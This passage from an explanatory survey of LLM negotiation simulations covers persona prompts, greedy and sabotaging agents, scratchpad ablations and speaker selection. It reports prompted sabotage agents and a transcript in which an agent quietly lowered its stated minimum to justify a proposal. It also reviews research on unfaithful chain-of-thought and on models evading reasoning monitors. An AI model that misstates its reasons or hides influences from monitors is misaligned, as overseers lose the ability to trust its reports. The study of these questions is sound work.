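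**Conflict modes** come from the Thomas-Kilmann instrument, a well-known questionnaire about handling disagreement. Liu and colleagues use three of its five modes. Competing parties hold firm and put their own interests first. Avoiding parties sidestep contentious issues and settle the easy ones first. Accommodating parties listen to others and cooperate when necessary. Everyone on a committee has the same mode, so ProMediate never places one competing physician among accommodating colleagues. A fourth condition assigns no mode.

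SoCRATES uses the same three names but defines two of them more strongly. Its avoiding parties withdraw from the conflict, and its accommodating parties place others' interests ahead of their own. Results for "accommodating" parties in the two benchmarks therefore come from parties given different instructions.

**The three incentives of the construction game** differ in how much a party should care about the others. Abdelnabi and colleagues express this as a formula. Among the packages above its threshold, an agent should propose the one with the highest value of

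own weight × own score + the sum, over the other parties, of (weight × estimated score)

A compromising party gives its own score no more weight than anyone else's. A greedy party gives its own score far more weight than the others'. A sabotaging party also puts itself first and, in one version, gives one chosen party's score a negative weight. The agents get only a description of this formula in words, and no program evaluates it.

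Greed counts as a manner here, because the greedy party keeps its points and threshold and so would give the same yes or no to a finished package. The sabotage prompt changes a party's preferences as well as its manner. It sets the value of no deal at 150 points, while the best possible deal is worth 100, so the party should refuse every package.

**Emotional reactivity** in SoCRATES is a number from 0 to 1 in the party's private profile. At 0 the text describes a calm, composed negotiator, and at 1 a volatile one who escalates. The benchmark uses only these two values, with both parties composed, both reactive, or one of each.

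**Cultural profiles** in SoCRATES make a party Korean, American or Chinese. The prompt summarizes the country's scores on the social psychologist Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of culture, which include acceptance of hierarchy, individualism and discomfort with uncertainty. All parties speak English so that language doesn't affect the comparison. Hofstede's scores are national averages, so a prompt that assigns them to one negotiator treats a loose statistical tendency as an individual's personality and gives two Korean parties the same personality.

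Yun and colleagues change only one of these features at a time, which makes it easier to attribute a difference in results to that feature. The mediator can read the conflict mode but has to infer reactivity and culture from what the parties say.

### When manner and limits conflict

The Green Alliance cares about only two issues, location and environment. Its prompt describes it as "very open to any compromise", but the middle option on both issues would give it 22 + 25 = 47 points, below its threshold of 50. It can accept four of the nine combinations of options, and each includes its favorite option on at least one of the two issues.

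An agent that respects the threshold must therefore insist on getting its way on at least one of the two issues, and an observer could easily think it was stubbornly ignoring the instruction to compromise. An agent that gives ground on both issues looks cooperative but has broken its limit. The other five agents have good reason to encourage this, since the moderate package described earlier satisfies all of them. The run then counts as a success, so a high success rate doesn't show that the Green Alliance's agent followed its instructions.

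The prompt does suggest which instruction takes priority. The remark about compromise follows a sentence about deals above the threshold, so a careful reader would apply it only to those deals. ProMediate is less clear about priority. An accommodating physician is told to be receptive to others but also to accept the strictest rule "under no circumstances". The prompt that generates the physician's thoughts repeats the assigned mode but then lets the agent change it. In SoCRATES, a party that really put others' interests first would disregard its own weights, which would then no longer predict what it accepts.

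Cultural profiles can also affect preferences. One of Hofstede's dimensions describes a preference for clear rules and predictability. A physician with a high score on it has a reason to support mandatory consultation, even though it goes against the physician's own ranking. If that physician accepts the mandatory rule, a researcher can't tell whether the cultural profile changed how the physician negotiated or what the physician wanted.

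### Whether agents follow these instructions

Limits are the easiest instructions to check because a program can add up the points. In the original experiments, 1.4 percent of GPT-4's proposals fell below the proposing party's own threshold, compared with 19 percent of GPT-3.5's. This kind of error has nearly disappeared in some newer models. The replication tested 14 models and found rates from 0.2 percent, for a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, to 24 percent.

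The ban on revealing scores is harder to assess. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-4 check the public answers for scores, and it found them in 25 percent of GPT-3.5's answers and none of GPT-4's. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues later found that the program caused most of the leaks in their own runs. When a model left out the markers around its public answer, the program showed the other parties text that should have stayed private, so a formatting mistake could be counted as a failure to keep scores secret.

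For conflict modes, Liu and colleagues relied on human raters, and the paper reports two sets of figures.

| Conversations rated | Raters | Naturalness (out of 5) | Expression of the mode (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Three per conversation | 4.35 | 3.87 |
| 60 | Twelve student volunteers | 4.18 | 3.61 |

The paper is inconsistent about the first set. The main text mentions three annotators, but an appendix describes 60 volunteers who each rated part of the material, with three ratings per conversation.

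On the raters' scale for the mode, 3 means that the mode is present but not dominant, 4 that it is clear and well integrated, and 5 that it is so strong that the conversation seems one-dimensional, so 5 is not the ideal score. Both averages are a little below 4, which suggests that the modes were usually visible and sometimes faint. The averages could hide a mixture, though, since equal numbers of 3s and 5s would also average 4. Under the guidelines, raters also judged whether a conversation reflected the intended mode, and competitiveness is easier to see when looking for it. Having raters guess the mode from the transcript would have been a stronger test.

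The consensus scores also suggest that the modes have an effect. Without a mediator, consensus rose over a conversation by about 19 percentage points between accommodating parties and by 7 between competing ones. But the model judge that gives these scores counts a cooperative tone as one of five signs of agreement, so some of the difference may come from politer wording rather than movement on the issues.

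To test emotional reactivity, Yun and colleagues generated pairs of conversations from the same scenario, changing only how reactive one party was supposed to be. They chose from four levels between 0 and 1. Three crowdworkers then picked the conversation in which that party seemed more reactive, and the majority decided. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Each model played the parties in 160 pairs.

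| Model playing the parties | Pairs in which raters picked the right conversation |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 74.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 70.4% |

All seven models changed their behavior in the intended direction more often than not. With 160 pairs, the margin of error is at least five points either way, so the top two are effectively tied. Raters could tell which party was meant to be more reactive, but their choices don't show how large the difference was. SoCRATES uses only the two extremes, which are presumably easier to tell apart than neighboring levels, so the instruction may work better in the benchmark than these figures suggest.

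Yun and colleagues tested only one manner, reactivity. For conflict modes and cultural profiles, they rely on earlier studies, including the ratings by Liu and colleagues. Those ratings are for Claude Sonnet 4, but SoCRATES uses DeepSeek-V3.2 to play the parties and defines the modes differently. The ratings may not apply to SoCRATES, since the table shows that models differ in how well they follow such instructions.

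### Adjusting the strength of a persona

A researcher may want to control how strongly a persona shapes what an agent says. Bo, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Influencing LLM Multi-Agent Dialogue via Policy-Parameterized Prompts*, divide a prompt into five components: the task and persona, the conversation memory, retrieved background knowledge, an optional reply template, and a set of weights. The weights set how much an agent should rely on its persona, memory and knowledge, not how much a party values an issue.

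The program converts each weight, a number from 0 to 2, into one of three written instructions, so the model never has to interpret the number. For a low persona weight, the program instructs the agent to leave its role implicit and concentrate on arguments. For a middle weight, it instructs the agent to reflect the role's perspective, and for a high weight, to state its role and position first and then justify them. Any weight above 1.25 counts as high, so 1.3 and 1.9 produce the same prompt.

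The weights can also change during the discussion. In each round the memory weight rises by 0.1 and the knowledge weight falls by 0.1, on the assumption that speakers first set out their case and later respond to one another. These gradual changes produce only a few abrupt changes in the wording of the prompt. If both weights start at 1, the knowledge instruction switches from middle to low in the second round, and the memory instruction switches from middle to high in the third. Another rule raises a weight again if the agent ignored that component in its last reply.

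Bo and colleagues tested this on ten-round discussions between three agents, for example a farmer, a conservationist and a community representative who debate public access to land. Rebuttals, use of evidence and shifts in position varied with the settings. The agents had no points to earn or deal to reach, so the discussions don't show whether a stronger persona changes what a committee agrees on. Position was also measured crudely, by comparing the wording of a reply with the wording of the persona, so a farmer who gives in while still talking about farmland could appear not to have moved. Each role ran on a different small model, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the role from the effect of the model.

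The same approach would suit a negotiation. A researcher could keep the physician's points fixed, vary only the strength of the persona, and see whether the final packages change.

### What one greedy or sabotaging party does

Abdelnabi and colleagues changed the incentives of some parties and left the others with an incentive to compromise. No agent knew the others' incentives. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues repeated the experiments with two other models. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended with an acceptable package.

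| Incentives | GPT-4 (original) | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compromising | 81 | 55 | 85 |
| Environmental group greedy | 57 | 80 | 95 |
| Company greedy | 27 | 45 | 50 |
| Two parties that benefit from the project greedy | 65 | 95 | 75 |
| All greedy | 26 | 50 | 15 |
| Environmental group sabotages, chooses its own target | 63 | 90 | 85 |
| Environmental group sabotages, given a target | 58 | 70 | 85 |

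In the original experiments, every change made agreement less common. A greedy company lowered the agreement rate far more than any other single party, which makes sense because it has a veto and writes the final proposal. In the replication, a greedy company again lowered the rate, though for GPT-4o mini the drop was two runs out of 20. But a greedy environmental group raised the rate for both models, and two greedy beneficiaries and both kinds of sabotage also raised it for GPT-4o mini.

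Some of these reversals could be chance. GPT-4o mini rose from 55 to 80 percent, or from 11 successful runs to 16, and a gap that large would appear nearly one time in five even if greed made no difference. The rises to 18 and 19 runs are less likely to be chance. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues suggest that one demanding party may lead the others to concede earlier or to form a broader coalition. Abdelnabi and colleagues had similarly noticed in their transcripts that compromising agents often repeated the majority's proposals when a saboteur made unpopular ones. An obvious outlier might help a weak model by giving the other five parties something to agree on, but neither team tested this explanation.

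The instructions had a more consistent effect on the individual agents. With GPT-4, the environmental group proposed packages worth more to itself when told to be greedy than when told to compromise, and the saboteur's proposals were worth less to the committee as a whole. A party the saboteur was told to target also scored lower. The replication found the same tendencies in both of its models, and Qwen2.5-72B's greedy party stood further above the group average than GPT-4o mini's. GPT-3.5 was the exception because its saboteur did not follow the instruction. The instructions' effect on the whole committee depended on which model played the other parties.

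In one transcript, the company's final proposal gave the greedy Green Alliance everything it wanted and left the company with 49 points, six below its threshold. The company's agent justified this by citing its 10-point bonus for a unanimous deal. By the published points, all five other parties would have accepted the package, so the bonus would have brought the company to 59. It is unclear from the prompt whether the bonus counts toward the threshold, so the agent may have broken its limit or made a shrewd deal.

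GPT-4's lower success rate with a saboteur may be mostly due to a stricter test of success. Because a saboteur doesn't want a deal, Abdelnabi and colleagues count a run as successful only if the package satisfies all five other parties. In the ordinary game, a package can also pass without the union or without the cities. Based on the published points, the stricter test cuts the number of acceptable packages from 55 to 32. In the harder version of the ordinary game, which has 30 acceptable packages and no saboteur, GPT-4 succeeded in 65 percent of runs, compared with 63 or 58 percent with a saboteur. This comparison is imperfect because the two sets contain different packages, which may not be equally hard to find. Scoring the all-compromising runs by the stricter test would show how much the saboteur contributed.

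## Thought-generation prompts and the choice of speaker

Private instructions set a party's goals and manner but not when it speaks, so the program has to choose a speaker for every turn. In ProMediate, the choice depends on the parties' private thoughts. This method comes from research on chatbots in casual group conversations.

### The Inner Thoughts framework

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts*, wanted a chatbot that joins a group chat when it has something to add. (ProMediate's lead author is a different Liu.) They first tried to predict the next speaker from the last five messages of real chat logs. GPT-4o was right 70 percent of the time when a message addressed one person. But 95 percent of messages were open to everyone, and for those it was right only 12 percent of the time, about the same as guessing.

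They concluded that the transcript leaves out much of what makes people speak. To find out what that was, they had 24 people chat on Slack in groups of three, then go through each conversation message by message and explain why they had spoken or kept quiet. Participants most often mentioned relevance to their own knowledge or interests. They also considered whether information was missing, whether someone had already made the point, and whether they were talking too much. The researchers turned eight such considerations into criteria for scoring an agent's thoughts.

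The resulting framework has five stages:

1. **Trigger.** A new message, or ten seconds of silence, starts a new batch of thoughts.
2. **Retrieval.** The program looks for stored memories related to the latest message. These can include the agent's objectives, knowledge and earlier thoughts.
3. **Formation.** The model writes quick reactions to the last few messages and more deliberate thoughts based on the memories.
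4. **Evaluation.** A model rates from 1 to 5 how strongly the agent would want to express each thought.
5. **Participation.** If anyone may speak, the agent does so when its best thought reaches a set threshold. If someone else has been asked a question, it interrupts only above a separate threshold.

Two formulas control what comes to mind and what gets said. The first scores a memory:

Relevance = similarity to the message × importance × 0.95^(steps since the memory was last used)

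The program ignores memories that score below 0.3. A memory with a similarity of 0.5 and an importance of 1 therefore falls just below the cut-off after ten steps without use. The second formula scores a thought:

Motivation = average rating × 1.02^(turns since the agent last spoke)

The average reflects the model's uncertainty. If the model assigns a 60 percent probability to a rating of 4, 30 percent to 3 and 10 percent to 5, the average is 3.8. After ten turns of silence, the second factor raises this to 4.6. Before rating a thought, the model must write down reasons for and against expressing it, because the researchers found that this made it less likely to overrate thoughts. The agent stores unspoken thoughts and can return to them when the conversation reaches a suitable subject.

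To evaluate the framework, Liu, Wu and colleagues simulated 100 casual conversations among four agents. Half used Inner Thoughts. In the other half, a version of GPT-3.5 trained on chat logs predicted the next speaker, who then answered from a fixed persona. Ten raters each watched five pairs of conversations, with one of each type in every pair, and preferred Inner Thoughts 82 percent of the time. But the two types differed in both what agents said and when they spoke, so the result doesn't show how much the choice of speaker contributed.

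The researchers set the thresholds and rates by trial and error and left tests of the individual parts to later work. A small study with people suggests that the settings matter. Twelve participants chatted in pairs with three versions of the bot. Six preferred the version with a threshold of 3.59, and only two preferred the one with a threshold of 4.09, which seven called the worst. The more popular version also occasionally made a quick remark below its threshold, so the threshold may not fully explain the difference.

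All of these conversations were small talk, with no deal to reach. The researchers suggest that a negotiating agent could instead rate its thoughts by strategic value.

### ProMediate's version for negotiators

For ProMediate, Liu and colleagues kept the memories and motivation scores but had the parties write only deliberate thoughts, without quick reactions. Their prompt places the agent in "a realistic multi-party negotiation" and asks for thoughts that reflect its memory, strategy, goal and opinions. Eight numbered guidelines follow:

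1. The agent writes a set number of thoughts that it would be likely to have at this point.
2. Its memories and previous thoughts should strongly influence the new ones. Some should be thoughts it would keep to itself and others thoughts it would be eager to express, which gives the scoring step a real choice.
3. The agent should remember its conflict mode but may depart from it if it gives a reason.
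4. Each thought must have fewer than 15 words. The physician has room for a simple trade, such as "I could accept mandatory consultation if physicians keep full control of evaluation", but not for a comparison of several packages.
5. The thoughts must differ from one another.
6. They must fit the context, which includes the conversation so far.
7. The agent should always check the current consensus "on the contract". If it is satisfied, it doesn't need to write any thoughts.
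8. If some terms still concern it, it should concentrate on the unsettled issues.

The word "contract" suits the Hopkins HMO scenario better than the drug committee, whose members are writing a policy, though a capable model will probably interpret it correctly. Another instruction is not to force an interest in subjects that have little to do with the agent, which makes more sense in small talk than in a meeting where every issue needs an answer.

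Below the guidelines, the prompt describes every agent as willing to compromise and find a middle ground, even though its final goal is the best outcome for itself. Competing parties receive this sentence too, which may partly explain why consensus rises somewhat even among them. It also makes the competing condition milder than its name suggests.

The seventh guideline can also distort the measurement of agreement. A party with no thoughts can't be chosen to speak, so satisfied members tend to fall silent while dissatisfied ones keep talking. ProMediate's model judge updates a party's position on an issue only when that party mentions the issue. If the nurse opposes mandatory consultation early on but finds a later version acceptable, and so has nothing more to say, the judge will still count the nurse as an opponent.

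### How a thought wins the floor

Suppose the pharmacist has just proposed mandatory consultation and two new posts. The thoughts and ratings below are invented. The last column shows each rating multiplied by the original framework's factor for silence.

| Member | Best thought | Rating | Turns since last spoke | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Mandatory consultation insults doctors. I should offer voluntary consultation instead. | 4.5 | 2 | 4.68 |
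| Nurse | Nobody has asked how this would work on night shifts. | 3.9 | 8 | 4.57 |
| Administrator | Two new posts cost too much, but one might be possible. | 4.1 | 3 | 4.35 |
| Pharmacist | I should explain again why we need two posts. | 2.8 | 1 | 2.86 |
| Second pharmacist | None (satisfied with the proposal) | – | 5 | – |

The physician has the highest score and speaks next, and the model turns the physician's thought into a full remark. The nurse has a lower rating than the administrator but ranks higher because the nurse has been silent longer. If every rating stayed the same, the nurse would speak on the following turn, with a score of 4.66 to the physician's 4.59.

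A lot depends on the rating criteria. In one passage, Liu and colleagues describe an evaluator that considers both the conversation and the negotiation, using criteria such as relevance, usefulness and timing. In another, they say they adopted the evaluation prompts from Inner Thoughts, whose criteria come from casual chats. Under the Inner Thoughts criteria, the nurse's new question could easily be rated higher than the administrator's offer of one post, even if the offer would do more to settle the matter.

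The procedure is also slow. Each turn requires thoughts and scores for every party, although only one speaks, and a conversation takes one to three hours to generate.

### Random and fixed speaking orders

In the construction game, the speaking order does not depend on what the agents have to say. Abdelnabi and colleagues shuffle it for each block of six turns, so every party speaks equally often, but the gaps between its turns vary. An agent that speaks first in one block and last in the next speaks again only after ten other statements, and its prompt includes only the latest six. An agent can also speak last in one block and first in the next, in effect answering itself. With independent shuffles, this happens at least once in about 42 percent of runs.

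The speaking order probably also accounts for much of the difference between runs. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran each experiment 20 times with different speaking orders and set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choices, to zero. GPT-4's success rate therefore partly reflects how often the order suited the agents. Every party is still represented at the end, because the company can see the last six statements, one from each party, when it writes the final proposal.

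In SoCRATES, Yun and colleagues have the parties speak in a fixed rotation. Most of their conditions have only two parties, who simply alternate, with room for the mediator in between. With a third party, the order matters more, because each party always speaks directly after the same other party. The rotation also forces every party to say something on its turn, so a party in the avoiding mode can dodge the subject but can't stay silent and let the others argue, which it can do in ProMediate.

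How much a party speaks means different things under these rules. If the physician dominates a ProMediate meeting, it may be because of a strong interest in the outcome or a generous rating from the evaluator. In the other two designs, the program makes participation equal. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Abdelnabi and colleagues ran their scenarios under a different speaking rule, so the effect on the final deal is unknown. This would be easy to test by running the drug committee under all three rules with the same private instructions, preferably in a version with points so that a program could compare the packages.

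### Four kinds of private text

Papers on these simulations use words such as "thinking" and "reasoning" for several kinds of text. The table separates them by who asks for the text and what happens to it.

| Private text | Why the model writes it | Contents | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought | The researchers' prompt asks for it | A short reaction or intention | In ProMediate, the highest-scoring one becomes speech, and earlier ones return in later prompts |
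| Scratchpad | The researchers' prompt asks for it | Set steps, such as adding up scores | The program drops it after the turn |
| Plan | The researchers' prompt asks for it | Notes on options to try next | The program adds it to the same agent's next prompt |
| A reasoning model's own reasoning | Its developer trained it to reason before answering | Whatever the model works through | The provider may hide it or show a summary |

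In the construction game, if the company works out in its scratchpad that the ministry wants a £1 billion grant, that conclusion disappears unless the agent repeats it in its plan or public answer. Abdelnabi and colleagues added plans after noticing that agents referred to moves they intended to make later, such as opening with one option and then falling back to another.

The texts also differ in timing. In *Don't Wait to Reply*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out that a reasoning model starts to reason only when a message arrives, whereas people plan ahead during a conversation. ProMediate's parties are closer to people in this respect, because they write thoughts while others speak. An agent in the construction game produces nothing between its turns.

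A reasoning model in the construction game writes its own reasoning as well as the scratchpad, and this can improve results considerably. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues gave the same scratchpad instructions to Llama-3.3-70B and to a version of Llama of the same size that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. The ordinary model ended on an acceptable package in 60 percent of runs and never on a unanimous one. The reasoning version ended on an acceptable package in 90 percent of runs and on a unanimous one in 65 percent. Both models rarely proposed packages below their own thresholds, so better arithmetic is unlikely to explain the gain. The reasoning version seems to have been better at finding packages that suited the other agents.

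This training isn't enough to make a small model negotiate well. García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, tested a reasoning model from the same DeepSeek family with only 7 billion parameters. Its negotiations never ended on an acceptable package, and 48 percent of its proposals were below the proposing party's threshold.

### What the scratchpad's steps do to success

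Abdelnabi and colleagues tested five steps for an agent's private text:

- calculate its own score for each earlier proposal it can see;
- infer what the other parties prefer;
- write down three candidate packages above its threshold;
- select one package to propose;
- plan for its next turn.

They then ran an ablation, removing steps to see which ones helped. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues repeated the ablation with other models, as did García and colleagues. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended on an acceptable package. Every row except the first also includes the selection step.

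| Steps in the prompt | GPT-4, Abdelnabi and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, García and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, Carrasco Pollo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B, Carrasco Pollo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 30 | 65 | 95 |
| All | 15 | 70 | 60 | 90 |
| All except candidates | 45 | 70 | 60 | 90 |
| Earlier scores and others' preferences | 28 | 70 | 45 | 80 |
| Others' preferences and a plan | 81 | 80 | 55 | 90 |
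| A plan only | 60 | 70 | 55 | 90 |

GPT-4 agents reached agreement least often with the full set of steps, even though none of their proposals in that condition fell below the proposing party's threshold. Abdelnabi and colleagues explain that an agent that had listed several candidate proposals tended to select one that scored well for itself, while an agent without the list was more likely to adapt to the others. Also dropping the calculation of earlier scores raised success from 45 to 81 percent, perhaps for a similar reason, since those calculations also draw attention to the agent's own points.

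GPT-3.5 never succeeded without the steps and succeeded 20 percent of the time with all of them. Removing either the inference about others' preferences or the plan reduced its success rate to zero. The original experiments had already shown that the same set of steps can work best for one model and hold back another.

García and colleagues concluded that the steps are essential. In their runs, GPT-4o mini succeeded 30 percent of the time without them and 70 to 80 percent with them. But they ran each version only ten times, so the smallest of these gaps is three successes against seven. Without any steps, the company's agent proposed an acceptable package at some point in every run but usually ended on a different one, which suggests that it could not identify which package to keep.

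The effect on arithmetic is clearer in the same data. When GPT-4o mini had to calculate the scores of earlier proposals, 2 to 3 percent of its proposals fell below the proposing party's threshold, compared with 9 to 11 percent without that step. Success rates did not follow the same pattern, and the version with the most such errors had the highest rate, at 80 percent.

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of four steps. Selection was the only step they did not vary separately. GPT-4o mini did best with none of the four, at 65 percent. Qwen2.5-72B did best, at 95 percent, both with none of them and with all but the plan. Its worst result was 80 percent, a difference of three runs in 20, so the steps made little visible difference to it.

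The experiment shows that GPT-4o mini can do as well without the steps as with them, but it doesn't prove that the steps are harmful. Even if all 16 versions had a true success rate of 55 percent, the best would reach at least 70 percent by luck about nine times in ten, so a leading score of 65 percent is unremarkable.

GPT-4o mini succeeded in only one run out of 20 when it was told to calculate earlier scores, list candidates and make a plan, but was not told to infer the others' preferences. GPT-3.5 scored zero with the corresponding set of steps. An agent with these instructions uses its scratchpad to work on its own points and carries the result into its next turn. Qwen2.5-72B still succeeded in 90 percent of runs with the same steps, perhaps because it considered the other parties without being told to.

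The replications' results differ most for GPT-4o mini without any steps, at 30 and 65 percent. With ten runs in one and 20 in the other, the gap could be due to chance. The prompts also differed, because Abdelnabi and colleagues had not released the ones for their ablation and each team wrote its own. García and colleagues also count 77 acceptable packages in the original game, while the other two teams count 55, so their test of success may have been easier.

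### Comparing models that use the same scratchpad

Giving every model the same prompt favors the model for which the researchers chose it. Abdelnabi and colleagues picked the steps that worked best for GPT-4, then used them to test Gemini Pro, Mixtral and the Llama models. Gemini Pro might therefore have done better than 45 percent with other steps. GPT-4 itself did much worse when the prompt included all the steps, scoring 15 percent, slightly below GPT-3.5's 20 percent.

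Carrasco Pollo and colleagues warn that changing the steps could reverse the ranking of two models, but in their own experiment Qwen2.5-72B beat GPT-4o mini in all 16 versions. This is good evidence that Qwen is the better player of this game. Its lead ranged from 20 to 85 percentage points, however, so any single figure for how much better would be misleading.

The comparison between the models also depends on how success is measured. Qwen was better at assembling enough support for a deal, but it reached only five unanimous deals in 320 runs, compared with 27 for GPT-4o mini in the same number of runs. GPT-4o mini reached more unanimous deals in 11 of the 16 versions, and the two models tied in the other five. A company that wanted an AI system to negotiate for it might prefer Qwen, while a mediator looking for a deal that satisfies everyone might prefer GPT-4o mini.

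A fairer comparison would test each model with several scratchpads and report both the average and the best result. Researchers would also need to rerun the best-scoring version, since the highest of 16 scores is partly luck. The version without prescribed steps is especially worth testing on current reasoning models, because they already work through a problem before they answer, and a fixed procedure could distract them from a better one.

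The scratchpad also makes the experiments on greed harder to interpret. Compromising agents are told to consider what the others want and write a proposal that balances everyone's interests. Greedy agents are told to observe the others, look for a move that might maximize their own score, and come up with a plan, but they don't get the detailed instructions on adding up points. So when Abdelnabi and colleagues made the company greedy and success fell to 27 percent, they had changed both its incentive and its working method. The incentive may well explain most of the drop, but a cleaner experiment would change the goal and keep the steps the same.

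### Whether a thought shows why an agent acted

Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it reflects what actually led the model to its answer. The physician's agent might write that a compromise would protect doctors' autonomy and then accept voluntary consultation for a different reason, which would make its written reasoning unfaithful. Reasoning can also be faithful but false. In one of GPT-3.5's scratchpads, the agent made the absurd claim that the workers' union preferred to have no hiring preference for union members, but it may have based its proposal on that claim.

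Private texts are worth taking seriously because they can affect what agents say and do. In ProMediate, the program has the model express the winning thought, so that thought helps produce the speech. The scores also fully explain why one party spoke and another did not. In the construction game, changing the steps changed GPT-4's success rate by more than 60 percentage points, which would be very unlikely if the agents ignored what they had written.

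In some transcripts, agents use their written reasoning to revise a proposal. In one final proposal, the company's agent added up a package and got 44 points, 11 below its threshold. It then raised the government grant and cut the compensation to neighboring cities, which brought the total to exactly 55. A reader can check every number and see that the revision follows from the sum.

Other transcripts look more like justifications for a choice the agent had already made. In the run where the company's final proposal was worth only 49 points to it, the agent first correctly gives its minimum as 55 in the scratchpad, but a little later writes of a deal that "meets my minimum acceptable score of 49". After adding up the points, it lowered the minimum to match the total and still made the proposal.

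Even a sensible scratchpad can support more than one explanation of an agent's behavior. When the Green Alliance tried to sabotage the talks, the union's agent noted that this party's proposal differed from everyone else's. Abdelnabi and colleagues think such passages may show that agents can detect an intruder. But in the same scratchpad, the agent also calculated that two of the other proposals were worth 88 and 98 points to the union, and it chose the one worth 98. That score gave it a good reason to ignore the saboteur even if it suspected nothing.

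Research on reasoning models gives another reason for caution. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favored a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Both models are now old, but the results show that something can affect a model's answer without appearing in its explanation.

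Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind defend written reasoning in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They distinguish reasoning a model needs to solve a problem from reasoning that merely justifies an answer. When the researchers made tasks hard enough to require written steps, the models had to reveal much more of what they were doing.

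By this standard, a scratchpad is better evidence than a thought. Comparing several five-issue packages takes a lot of calculation, and a model like GPT-4 probably had to write much of it out. A much stronger model could do the same calculations without writing them down, so its scratchpad might be less informative even if it were tidier. A thought of fewer than 15 words involves hardly any calculation. The prompt also requires the thoughts to be varied and relevant, so the model may write one just because it needs another that differs from the rest.

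Researchers could test this on the drug committee by replacing the physician's winning thought with a different one and having the model write the speech again. The speech would probably change, which would confirm that thoughts influence what the parties say. To find out where the thoughts come from, the researchers could add a hidden influence, such as a line in the physician's private instructions saying that the physician owes the administrator a favor. If the physician then gave way on the new pharmacy posts more often, but the thoughts almost never mentioned the favor, they would be leaving out a real cause of the deal.

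## How the talks end and how agreement is measured

Yun and colleagues note that language models have no natural stopping point. They may keep talking after they have agreed, or repeat themselves indefinitely. Every simulation therefore needs a rule that ends the talks and a way to tell whether, or how far, the parties agree.

### Three ways to end the talks

| Simulation | When the talks end | How the result comes about |
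|---|---|---|
| Construction game | After 24 turns and a final proposal from the company | A program compares the proposal with the parties' scores |
| ProMediate | After a number of turns that grows with the number of issues and parties | A model judge rates how far the parties agree |
| SoCRATES | When every party signals agreement, when one walks out, or after 100 turns | The parties' own signals decide |

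ProMediate ends the talks without a vote when the parties' turns run out, whatever they have said. The drug committee's members keep talking even if they settle all three issues early, and the program cuts them off even if they are one remark away from a deal. Liu and colleagues argue that talks on several issues rarely end in full agreement, so they measure how agreement rises and falls rather than recording whether the parties agreed.

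In SoCRATES, a party can end its remark with a marker for agreement or impasse. SoCRATES instructs each party to signal agreement only after the other side has explicitly accepted its exact terms. The program reacts only to the markers, so two parties could, for example, both agree to mandatory consultation while only one of them expects discretion over borderline drugs.

The same meeting can produce a different result under each rule. Suppose four of the drug committee's five members accept a policy and the nurse holds out for better cover on night shifts. The construction game's rule allows one party without a veto to lose out, so the policy can pass. ProMediate's judge would give the meeting a fairly high consensus score. In SoCRATES the members would keep arguing, and if the nurse never gave in, the run would end as an impasse.

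### The power of the final proposal

Abdelnabi and colleagues tell the parties in the construction game that the company will put its final proposal to a test vote, but the program calculates every vote from the scores and thresholds. García and colleagues point out that the other five parties can therefore influence the outcome only by persuading the company to propose something they like better.

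Under the published scoring, the acceptable packages give the company between 55 points, its threshold, and 77. All three packages in the table include a mix of onshore and offshore buildings and £200 million in compensation for the cities, and all three meet the union's and the governor's thresholds.

| Package | Company | Ministry | Cities | Green Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate: £1.5 billion grant, two union jobs for every other job, wildlife precautions | 59 | 74 | 50 | 47 |
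| Best for the company: £2 billion grant, no union preference, wildlife precautions | 77 | 65 | 34 | 47 |
| Best unanimous deal for the company: £2 billion grant, no union preference, environmental improvements | 70 | 70 | 34 | 77 |
| **Threshold** | **55** | **65** | **31** | **50** |

The company gains 18 points by proposing its best package instead of the moderate one. The ministry drops to exactly its threshold, and the union loses its hiring preference, the issue it cares about most. The grant and the location alone are worth 50 points to the union, so the program counts it as in favor even if its agent has rejected such a deal in all four of its turns. A threat to refuse therefore affects the result only if the company's agent believes it.

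One advantage of automatic voting is that the result depends on the quality of the proposal and not on the reliability of the voters. If the agents voted themselves, a weak model might accept a package below its threshold because it added up the points wrongly, or just to be agreeable.

The rule also gives the company a reason to gamble. Each party's payoff is its score for the final package if the package passes, and its fallback if it fails. The company's fallback is 55 points, and it can't see the other thresholds. If its best package passes with probability p, the company can expect

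77p + 55(1 − p) = 55 + 22p

points. This is more than the 59 points from the moderate package whenever p is above 18 percent, even if the moderate package is certain to pass. An agent that cared only about points would often accept a high risk of failure, and each failure would lower the model's success rate. The prompts push the other way by urging every party to compromise.

The company's 10-point bonus for a unanimous deal raises the value of its best unanimous package from 70 points to 80, slightly above the 77 it could get by leaving out the Green Alliance. A company that knew everyone's scores would therefore include the Green Alliance, but only because of the bonus.

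In experiments, success depended heavily on the company's agent. Making it greedy cut GPT-4's success rate from 81 to 27 percent. Abdelnabi and colleagues also mixed models. Success fell to 50 percent when GPT-3.5 played the company and GPT-4 played everyone else, but only to 62 percent when GPT-3.5 instead played the parties that benefit from the project. As the company, GPT-3.5 often proposed packages below its own threshold, which made the talks fail even if everyone else was satisfied.

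### Measuring a deal with points

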